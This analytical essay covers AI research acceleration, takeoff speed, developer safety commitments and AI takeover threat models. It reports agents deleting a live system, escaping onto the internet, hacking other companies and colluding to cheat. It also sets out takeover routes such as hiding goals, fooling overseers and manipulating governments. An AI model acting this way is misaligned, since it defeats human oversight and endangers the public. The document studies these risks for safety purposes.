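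METR's main measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

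The estimate is sensitive to choices in the analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable ways of treating the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other laboratories lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for this drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

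The result depends a good deal on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, with the model Claude Mythos, and otherwise a steady pace. Including the unreleased models makes this reading much harder to defend.

Outsiders can't check the strongest part of the case. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's staff found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions, and it adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic also redacted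 the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to take METR's word on whether bottlenecks would prevent further acceleration, which is the question the elasticity of substitution was meant to settle.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In a review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research. On November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

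### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A doubling of speed supports the feedback model only if AI caused it. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but calls this very uncertain. It thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the pace first picked up.

One likely factor is a change in how companies train models. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, traces an earlier acceleration to the months when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived. Companies were also using more compute to run their models and relying more on reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from the success or failure of its attempts. Three of Epoch AI's four measures sped up around then. The fourth, based on a coding test called WeirdML V2, rose at a constant rate throughout.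 That test gives a model five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent RL training has not focused on. A new training method can therefore speed up capability gains without any feedback loop, and can do so more on some tasks than others.

Growth in compute may also explain some of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, but Tadepalli's objection concerns the compute that researchers use for experiments. If AI made every researcher several times as productive, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to buy proportionally more compute for their experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and research compute doubles a company's software progress, with labour contributing a factor of 1.46 and compute 1.37. Tadepalli calculates that with such a scale-up, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.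 The scale-up is inferred from incentives, which is weaker evidence than a record of the compute Anthropic's researchers used. But if it happened, extra compute caused much of the acceleration that METR credits to AI, and a feedback loop running on fixed hardware would be weaker than the headline figure suggests.

### Ten times the labour for twice the progress

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result to the productivity of Anthropic's researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The calculation has three steps:

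1. Capability depends on training compute as well as software. If compute grows at its old rate and overall progress doubles, software must be improving about two to three times as fast as before.
2. Software progress depends on experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments has not sped up, labour must have risen by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times.
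3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas faster, so the boost has to keep growing merely to hold the new pace. After several months it may need to be around tenfold.

Cotra compares this to researchers who live through ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelvefold, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's ratio, though self-reports on this subject have been unreliable in the past. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report and found that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. The survey summary had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

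The volume of code gives a rougher check. When Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in code per engineer, the METR researcher Thomas Kwa estimated that overall research output would have risen to 2.8 times its earlier level, the square root of eight, if coding had taken up half of a researcher's time and the rest of the job could partly make up for any shortage of code. Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree about the conclusion. The added code may also be worth less per line than the old code. One reader pointed out that when code takes so little effort to produce, a team can test many more product ideas and still find good ones about as often as before.

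Cotra rightly presents the tenfold figure as a sign of how powerful AI assistance has become, but the figure also implies steep diminishing returns. If doubling the pace takes ten times the labour, a second doubling would take far more than another modest improvement in the assistants. People who accept METR's measurements but disagree about an explosion mainly disagree about whether AI can supply labour that fast.

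Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also estimates that the company's model Claude led 26 percent of its research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings. The share doesn't measure how much AI speeds up the work. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and left the rest untouched, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast, because people would still need the usual time for the other 74 percent. AI also helps with work that humans lead, so the real effect is larger. The steep rise over six months is more informative than the level.

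### Pretraining loss and training compute

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on November 22 by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes tracking AI progress by how well a model predicts text it has never seen. This method does not depend on benchmarks or staff opinion. The usual measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, which reflects how unlikely the model rated each successive fragment of text, on average, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

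In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the losses of 13 models on the same set of OpenAI's own code. They fitted two straight lines to the losses, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, which is 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss normally requires more compute than the last.

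A sevenfold faster fall in loss does not imply that capability is growing seven times faster, because nobody knows how much capability a 0.1 reduction in loss adds. The steep line also covers less than a year. We can't tell from the curve why loss fell faster, since larger training runs, better algorithms and help from AI would all lower it. Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, but this is a forecast about the feedback loop rather than an observation of it.

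The measure also leaves out the second stage of training, in which companies use RL. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss. On a capability index, o3 scored 149 and GPT-4o only 127, largely because of RL. Capability growth can therefore speed up while loss stays the same. METR's index and OpenAI's loss record are useful together because each captures something the other misses, and both became steeper within about the same year.

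Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 with the company's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum discussion of Kaplan's figures, one participant notes that the largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them.

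For the feedback model, this supports the idea that software can improve quickly even if training runs don't keep getting larger. It is much weaker evidence about experiments, because a company might train its final model with little compute after running a huge number of tests to find out how. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

### What full automation would change

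Davidson concludes from METR's assessment that full automation of AI research now looks considerably closer, because AI is already better at research than Davidson had realised and is improving faster, but that an intelligence explosion after that point looks only moderately more likely. Davidson divides the feedback loop that would drive such an explosion into three stages: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI.

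The link from capability to labour now seems much stronger to Davidson than before, because a moderate rise in the index came with a large rise in useful labour. The link from effort back to capability seems only slightly stronger. RL also made progress easier for a time, and anyone who doubts that AI labour caused the acceleration has more reason to credit RL, since something must have caused it.

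Compute might limit how much extra labour adds to total research effort. Davidson argues that a doubling of speed without a matching rise in compute rules out the strictest bottleneck theories, in which extra labour achieves almost nothing. Cotra's figures also count against these theories. A ceiling of two on research effort, as in the table above, is hard to reconcile with software that improves two to three times as fast as before. A ceiling of ten would fit the data, and nobody would have noticed it yet. Davidson's argument also assumes that only labour has accelerated. If Tadepalli is right that research compute rose too, the past year doesn't show what happens when compute stays fixed.

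People are currently another bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has found its engineers cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which holds that the parts of a process that have not been sped up limit the speed of the whole. Full automation would remove the human reviewers, or at least let a company in a hurry remove them, but the laboratory would still have to wait for experiments. Today's measurements could therefore understate the speed of a fully automated laboratory, because people still slow the work down, or overstate it, because companies are still adding chips and have not yet reached the harder ideas.

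For the same reason, we cannot tell from the 2026 data whether r is above 1 in the relevant sense. We would need to observe AI doing all the research on fixed hardware through several doublings. So far, companies have shown that people and AI, with growing compute, work at perhaps twice their former speed, mostly on tasks with clear answers. Davidson says of an explosion that it "could go either way".

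### The AI Futures Project's revised forecast

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI alone, which puts reality about five months ahead of their own scenario, *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of a speedup that large by November below 4 percent.

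They forecast when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, which is roughly the point at which a company would choose its AI with no human researchers over the world's best human team with no AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, gave even odds of reaching it before 2029. Now all of them think it will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Their individual estimates of the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent.

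| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's existing model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the trend in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research speedup per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on automated work | Late 2027 |
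| Extending staff reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods extend trends from the same company over the same year. The February date is also less reliable because Lifland and colleagues got it by keeping only the rare runs of their model that matched METR's estimate. The model had given that result less than a 4 percent chance, so the model may be wrong, and the runs they kept may be a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error and could not settle on an explanation. Requiring the runs to also match a 1.2-fold speedup in May pushes the forecast later.

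Several of the methods include no feedback. Extending the recent trend in research taste, for example, predicts a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027 even if progress doesn't speed up. The date could therefore be right without an explosion following, and an explosion could still happen if the date is wrong. Davidson's simple model, which the group also consulted, gives superintelligence in around a year, but only if software improvements alone can sustain the feedback loop.

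Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher is somewhat less likely than not to exist in 2027, but would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. The data are noisy, and when growth compounds, a small error in the estimated rate of acceleration can change the predicted date a lot.

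## How takeoff speed limits monitoring and response

Monitoring can prevent a catastrophe only if people finish responding before the point of no return. They have to detect the danger, decide what to do and carry out the decision, so the condition is:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < warning time

Warning time starts at the first detectable sign, so a company that runs the right test three months late has three months less to respond.

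Faster AI progress shortens the warning time but does little to speed up courts or parliaments. Suppose at the old pace, two years would pass between the first clear sign of danger and the point of no return. The sign might be a model that sabotages safety research, and the point of no return might be a successor that nobody can switch off. The gap would shrink to 12 months at twice the old pace, 2.4 months at ten times, and one month at 24 times.

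Suppose also that somebody notices the sign immediately, and that a developer then needs a month to restrict and repair its model, a regulator needs six months to investigate and enforce an order, and governments need two years to negotiate a treaty and put it into effect.

| Pace of progress | Warning time | Developer (1 month) | Regulator (6 months) | Treaty (24 months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 24 months | 23 months to spare | 18 months to spare | Futile, but only just |
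| 2 times | 12 months | 11 months to spare | 6 months to spare | Futile, 12 months late |
| 10 times | 2.4 months | 1.4 months to spare | Futile, 3.6 months late | Futile, almost 22 months late |
| 24 times | 1 month | Futile, but only just | Futile, 5 months late | Futile, 23 months late |

A response comes too late once progress reaches 24/n times the old pace, where n is the number of months the response takes. For the regulator, which takes 6 months, the limit is four times the old pace. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before. At that pace the regulator would still have enough time, but with 6 months to spare instead of 18. These limits depend on the two-year gap, which is invented. If only one year of progress at the old pace separated the sign from the point of no return, the regulator would already be too late at double speed.

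Slow detection hurts the fastest responders most. If the developer tests its models every three months, it may not see the sign until three months after it appears. Its total response time would then rise from one month to four, and the fastest pace it can handle would fall from 24 times the old pace to 6 times. The same delay would lower the regulator's limit only from 4 times to about 2.7 times.

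AI could also speed up parts of the response, such as searching records or drafting rules. But elections and negotiations would still take time, and William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that people cannot always leave such problems to future AI systems. Deciding how to respond before a warning sign appears is a more dependable way to save time.

### Capability thresholds and if-then commitments

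Several AI companies have tried to do this with if-then commitments. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives their general form: if a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary. The "if" part is a capability threshold, such as the ability to guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. A company whose model crossed that threshold would have to stop users from getting such help, and perhaps guard the model's files against theft.

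Karnofsky reserves these commitments for protections that are expensive or take long preparation. A company can adopt a cheap protection as soon as the risk seems plausible. The commitments let developers work without burdensome restrictions until they need them, but this rests on two assumptions about capability. Tests must reveal a dangerous ability before anyone can use it to cause a catastrophe, and models must not improve much between tests. If they do, a model could be well below the threshold at one test and far above it at the next.

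Testing also gets slower as models get better. A model that can't answer textbook questions about pathogens clearly can't guide an amateur through making a weapon, so failing an easy test is enough to reassure people. Once models pass the easy tests, passing does little to show whether they could provide that guidance. Karnofsky therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice, such as having the model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. These are far more informative but expensive and difficult to run, so detecting a dangerous capability may take longer just as the warning time shrinks.

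Anthropic (2026) described running into this problem with biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic adopted the stricter protections as a precaution, but found that its uncertainty was a weak argument for asking other companies or governments to act.

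According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company lengthened one of its intervals between comprehensive assessments in October 2024, from three months' worth of improvements to six, because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to develop better tests. It also dropped a rule requiring a sixfold buffer between a model and a threshold, because it considered the science too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

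A company can also schedule tests by progress instead of by date. Anthropic's 2024 rules called for a new assessment whenever effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, had grown fourfold. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a figure Anthropic uses as an illustration, an assessment is due about every seven and a half months. If progress were ten times faster, one would be due every 23 days, and a fixed six-month interval would contain five years of progress at the old pace. The progress rule would still call for tests at the right times, but a company couldn't finish a laboratory trial that takes months before the next assessment was due.

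Tests before release also miss problems that appear only in use. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts in security, investigations and AI about detecting systems that have escaped human control. They describe a case from December 2025 in which an Amazon Web Services coding agent, assigned to fix a routine bug, deleted and rebuilt the live system, which it had assessed as the most efficient solution. This caused a 13-hour outage. Bollinger and colleagues recommend watching for signs such as unusual traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models. They think outsiders should start building such monitoring now, but concede that public information alone cannot reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. If takeoff lasts only weeks, developers and cloud companies are therefore the only parties likely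 to notice a loss of control in time.

### What developers changed in 2026

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic originally committed to temporarily pause training if its models outgrew its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

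Anthropic removed that commitment on February 24, 2026. It argues that if one company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the cautious company can no longer do useful safety research. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now promises to delay development in only two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a model that crosses its threshold for automated research, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close behind. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. In April it added that it might also consider pausing in other circumstances.

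Neither promise covers a close race between developers with weak protections, as in the race ending of *AI 2027*. The company would have to decide what to do at the time, with competitors a few months behind. An if-then commitment is valuable mainly because the company makes that decision before the warning time begins.

How much Anthropic gave up is debatable. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, note that a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic relax its protections if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protections. They also report Anthropic's argument that the old rules discouraged it from admitting that it had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause. They disliked the change at first but came to think it better than a promise nobody would keep, though they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse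 to weaken their own policies. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports a harsher reaction from outsiders who believe Anthropic broke its word. Some of them now consider every developer's safety commitments worthless.

Version 3.0 also dropped an earlier capability threshold, a change that drew less notice. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic would have had to explain in detail how it had made the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 kept only a later threshold, for AI that doubles the pace of progress. Waiting for that threshold leaves less time to respond. Anthropic acknowledges that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds with milder requirements.

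In place of the pause commitment, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and promises a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. Outsiders now learn much more than before, especially about unreleased models. But these reports would still be slow in a fast takeoff. If AI progress were ten times as fast as before, about ten months' worth would happen in 30 days. At 24 times, the 30 days would take up the whole warning time in the example above.

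Anthropic's announcement on November 10 that it had met the research threshold shows how hard it is to recognise when this happens. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner and Beacon Bot, 2026) compares three versions of the company's filing to sell shares to the public. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, and on November 2 it added that this had happened before. On November 9, it said that its newest released model did not appear to meet the threshold. That is consistent with the next day's announcement, which was a forecast about the company's research as a whole.

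Acting on a forecast saves time, because benchmark scores rise only after the research behind them is done. Zinner and Beacon Bot also report METR's calculation that Anthropic's August figures, which cover the period up to mid-July, imply a 1.97-fold acceleration, just below the threshold of 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. If it had, almost four months passed before the announcement, which is a third of the warning time available at double speed in the example.

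The declaration commits Anthropic to several projects but not to slowing down. Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development work and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans new security research, systematic alignment tests of its models, and better ways to find weaknesses in its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished the safeguards project in October, about a month before announcing that it had met the threshold. Most of the projects would help Anthropic detect problems sooner, but none includes a deadline for acting on the findings. Anthropic also warns that by this stage AI systems may be doing much of the risk analysis and may be able to manipulate the evidence.

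Developers can also act without a prior commitment. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after about 1,200 of its internal agents reached the internet without permission. But a company that pauses alone faces the competition that Anthropic describes.

Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its premises but will slow down only if the whole industry does. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. They said the world might need the option to buy time and did not yet have it.

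### The first critical try

All of these measures assume that people will still be able to respond after the first serious failure. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that they may not be. Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures and trying again. But once a misaligned AI is capable enough to kill everyone, one failure leaves nobody to try again. Alignment methods therefore have to work the first time people depend on them at that level of capability, which he calls the first critical try.

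Practice on weaker systems may not be enough to prepare for stronger ones. If a misaligned AI hides its intentions until it can win, as MIRI expects, its behaviour in earlier tests is weak evidence of what it will do later. Methods that work on a system less capable than its overseers may also fail on one that understands those methods better than its overseers do. Bollinger and colleagues raise a similar problem for regulators, who often improve rules by learning from products already in use. A loss of control might be irreversible, leaving regulators no chance to apply what they learned.

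People who expect gradual progress can accept that some AI will be the first one able to take over, but argue that it need not differ much from the system before it. If capabilities grow in small steps, some misaligned systems will probably misbehave before they are strong enough to succeed, and researchers can study them. The Amazon outage was a useful failure of this kind because people could see what had happened and restore the service. Society can also adapt. Karnofsky suggests that if AI made fraud much easier, early incidents might lead banks to invest in better detection, using the same AI, before the losses became very large.

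A faster takeoff leaves people less time to learn from failures. Suppose each round of learning, in which people notice a failure, find its cause, repair the model and test it again, takes three months. The two-year gap in the earlier example then allows eight rounds at the old pace and four at double that pace. At ten times the old pace, the gap closes before people can complete one. AI might shorten each round by doing much of the safety research, but researchers would have to trust its work before they knew whether it was misaligned.

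More rounds help only if the failures are visible and resemble the failure that matters. A model that hides its goals could pass all eight rounds. Gradual progress therefore weakens Yudkowsky's argument but doesn't refute it. Rejecting the argument entirely also requires believing that weaker systems will reveal the problems of stronger ones.

### The GovAI paper

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published on September 28, 2026, argues that automated research could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to a field that now has thousands, and so set off an intelligence explosion. Its 22 authors include Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

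The paper's most specific projection depends on r, the returns to research effort in the feedback model. According to Sina's *AI一年进展或压缩到五周，辛顿、 Bengio等22位顶尖学者联名警告* (2026), the paper cites estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If returns stayed that high after full automation, and neither computing power nor data became a bottleneck, progress could become ten times faster in about 18 months, so that a year of today's progress would take about five weeks. The bottleneck condition matters because r has to exceed about 1.8 when the model treats compute as a separate input, and most of the estimated range is below that. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, notes that Chan and colleagues consider the explosion far from certain and list limited compute, diminishing returns and long training runs among the possible obstacles.

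A rising pace is harder to plan for than a fast but constant one. Suppose progress accelerates smoothly from the old pace to ten times that pace over 18 months, and the first clear sign of danger appears at the start. The two years of progress in the earlier example then take about 11 months. After six months, the pace is only about 2.2 times the old one, and 15 months' worth of progress remain. A regulator who assumed the pace would stay at that level would expect to have seven months left, enough for a six-month procedure, but would actually have only five. This is one way to understand the warning, quoted by Stan, that "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close".

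The paper also explains why faster research might not produce a faster defence. AI could speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, transport and administer a vaccine. Deploying a vaccine would therefore still take a long time even if AI cut the time needed to design it to almost nothing.

Chan and colleagues make three groups of recommendations: help governments see how far companies have automated research, develop ways to steer or restrain an intelligence explosion, and prepare society for its effects. They present all these recommendations as preparation for an intelligence explosion, but many would make sense without one.

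| Recommendation | Does it depend on a fast takeoff? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Companies report how much research AI does and how fast AI improves | No | Governments need this to learn which kind of takeoff is happening |
| Auditors work inside AI companies | Partly | Periodic inspections might be enough if warning lasted years |
| Companies meet safety requirements, isolate AI research from the internet and share information about incidents | No | Agents already escape their limits at today's pace |
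| Governments limit how fast capabilities may grow | Yes | Slow progress would rarely reach the limit |
| Someone can shut down high-stakes experiments | Partly | In a slow takeoff, governments could create this power after the first signs |
| States clarify how deterrence would apply | Mostly | The danger is that a small lead quickly becomes decisive |
| States prepare agreements to pace progress, and the tools to verify them | Partly | A slow takeoff leaves more time to negotiate after the danger is visible |
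| AI follows the law, and citizens can challenge harmful uses | No | People can misuse AI at any speed |
| Governments write emergency plans for cyberattacks, pandemics, job losses and loss of control | No | Each could happen without an explosion, though with more time to improvise |

A government can adopt the measures marked "no" without knowing how fast takeoff will be. For several of the others, takeoff speed mainly determines whether they must be in place before the first sign of danger.

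The speed limit looks like a sensible precaution, since it would impose little burden if progress stayed slow, but the speed is hard to measure. METR's estimate was so uncertain, even with inside access, that a regulator enforcing a limit of twice the old pace could not confidently tell whether a company had obeyed it.

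## How capable an AI must be to seize power, and where control works

How long people have to respond also depends on how much an AI must do before they can no longer stop it. People have longer if it needs an army and its own factories than if it needs only an internet connection. Christiano's definition of a takeover helps to specify when that point is reached. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, Christiano means that AI systems pursue their own goals and make the decisions, and that even the American president would be as powerless against them as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition also covers a world in which nobody dies and AI still depends on human workers.

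Threat models disagree about how capable an AI must be to seize power. A somewhat superhuman AI outperforms the best experts, but they could follow its methods given enough time. A vastly superhuman AI could use science that no expert understands. *Attack graphs for AI takeover* (Morgan S, 2026) makes a similar distinction. Morgan S thinks a wildly superintelligent AI could probably build an exotic weapon, while a lesser AI would probably have to rely on science that people already know. The lesser AI might start with a small unauthorised operation inside its developer, then gain more computing power, internet access and money. An attack graph, a type of diagram from computer security, lists the steps an intruder might take and shows which lead to others. People can study these steps in advance and try to block them.

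### Copies, money, armies and workers

A company that has trained a model can run as many copies as its chips allow, so having enough copies is the easiest requirement to meet. Getting the copies to cooperate no longer looks difficult either. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, recount how agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and by July were hacking other companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on their tasks and obtain resources. They argued, put pressure on one another and chose leaders. *Ajeya Cotra* (Patel, 2026), an interview with one of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack, says in its subtitle that this might be the clearest warning shot we ever get. These agents were not vastly superhuman, so cooperation on this scale doesn't require an AI that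 is. But several of the groups disappeared and had to start again, which falls far short of surviving a determined effort to remove them.

Acting together without being stopped is harder. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research, imagines large teams of AIs that are "quite superhuman". Training has rewarded them for cheating that nobody caught, and eventually they cheat together on something much bigger. An AI assigned to report conspiracies reports them, but the people who investigate can't understand the work well enough to find anything wrong. These AIs must be able to do work their overseers can't understand, which requires less capability than inventing new physics.

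Patel, the host, doubted that AIs would conspire at all. He argued that parents punish children for cheating, yet the next generation doesn't form an alliance against them. Greenblatt replied that evolution gave children social instincts, and that training pushes AI towards high scores much harder than upbringing pushes a child. Patel pointed out that developers also train AI to behave well far more intensively than any parent could. Greenblatt conceded that it is unclear which pressure has the greater effect.

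In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, Karnofsky (2023) suggests a benchmark for computing and money. An AI meets it if, given a copy of itself, it could plausibly run thousands of copies with access to tens of millions of dollars, and withstand an attempt by a few private companies to shut it down. Somewhat superhuman hacking and business skill might be enough for that. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) notes that AI agents have already broken into other people's systems and broken out of their own, but in October still classed full escape as hypothetical. Withstanding a few companies is much easier than withstanding a government that can order data centres to shut down. An AI that stays on its developer's systems needs to acquire less, because it already runs on one of the world's largest collections of chips and the developer pays for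 the electricity.

*A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) names three ways an AI could deal with governments' armies: take over their weapons, build its own, or get them not to fight. A somewhat superhuman AI could take over weapons only if the armed forces had already put them under software it could reach. To build an arsenal, it would need factories and a good deal of time, unless it were capable enough to invent weapons that were much faster to make. Getting an army to stand down might take the least ability, since people have done it in coups through threats, promises and good timing, and an AI with many copies could work on many officers at once.

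Independence from human labour probably takes longest, because somebody has to mine metals, repair power stations and run chip factories. In Patel's November debate, Erdil forecast that AI in 2027 would be able to control robots doing simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed, which is far from running a chip factory. A vastly superhuman AI might close the gap with new kinds of machines, while a somewhat superhuman one would need millions of ordinary robots, and people to build the first of them. But an AI could take power while it still needed human workers, as every human ruler has. In *AI 2027*, the AI rules through institutions that trust it and waits for the robots before it kills anyone. Dependence on labour therefore limits how soon an AI could do without people more than how soon it could take control.

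### Christiano's route from a company to a government

Christiano set out his current view in November 2026, in three public lectures in Toronto and an interview with Patel. He had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board but said he was speaking as a private citizen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes his account of how superintelligence could arrive, and Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises what could follow:

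1. AI does more and more of the work of AI research, so the amount and quality of research labour rise rapidly.
2. A developer produces systems much better than people at almost everything.
3. A group of the developer's internal agents gains effective control of the company and copies itself to computers outside.
4. Billions of copies take control of the infrastructure of the internet.
5. They overthrow the US government.

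According to Patel's summary, Christiano argued that even an AI trained entirely inside a data centre, without years of experience in the outside world, could have abilities that leave people little chance of competing with it.

In the lectures he also described how an AI might weaken the government's response by recruiting human allies and playing people with conflicting goals against each other (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If a government then took drastic steps to shut the AI down, an ordinary person couldn't tell whether the trouble came from the AI itself or from a government or technology company abusing it. This confusion lowers the capability a takeover requires, because an AI has less need to defeat an army whose commanders disagree about whom to fight.

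Christiano gave several probabilities, and they rest on different assumptions:

| Event | Period | Assumption | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One year | Developers do not slow down | About one in three |
| AI takeover | One year | None stated | Closer to 10 percent than 1 percent |
| AI takeover | One year | Full speed, without precautions that cause much delay | Significantly more than 10 percent |
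| AI takeover | Three years | Development as fast as possible | Something like a coin flip |

The 10 percent figure presumably includes some chance that developers slow down, which the one-in-three figure leaves out. It would therefore be a mistake to divide the first by the second and conclude that superintelligence leads to a takeover about 30 percent of the time.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that two developments helped change Christiano's mind: OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, and METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Both are good evidence that AI can automate research with clear measures of success, but much weaker evidence about whether an AI could manipulate or defeat a government.

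### Weak security and the case for a pause

Christiano thinks developers may well want to slow down within a year or two because their systems have begun to look dangerous. If poor security lets an adversary steal the most capable model, or the methods for making it, a developer that stops hands the adversary the lead. Gibbs reports that Christiano thinks one of the most likely routes to disaster is that the United States decides further development is unsafe after an adversary already has the important technology.

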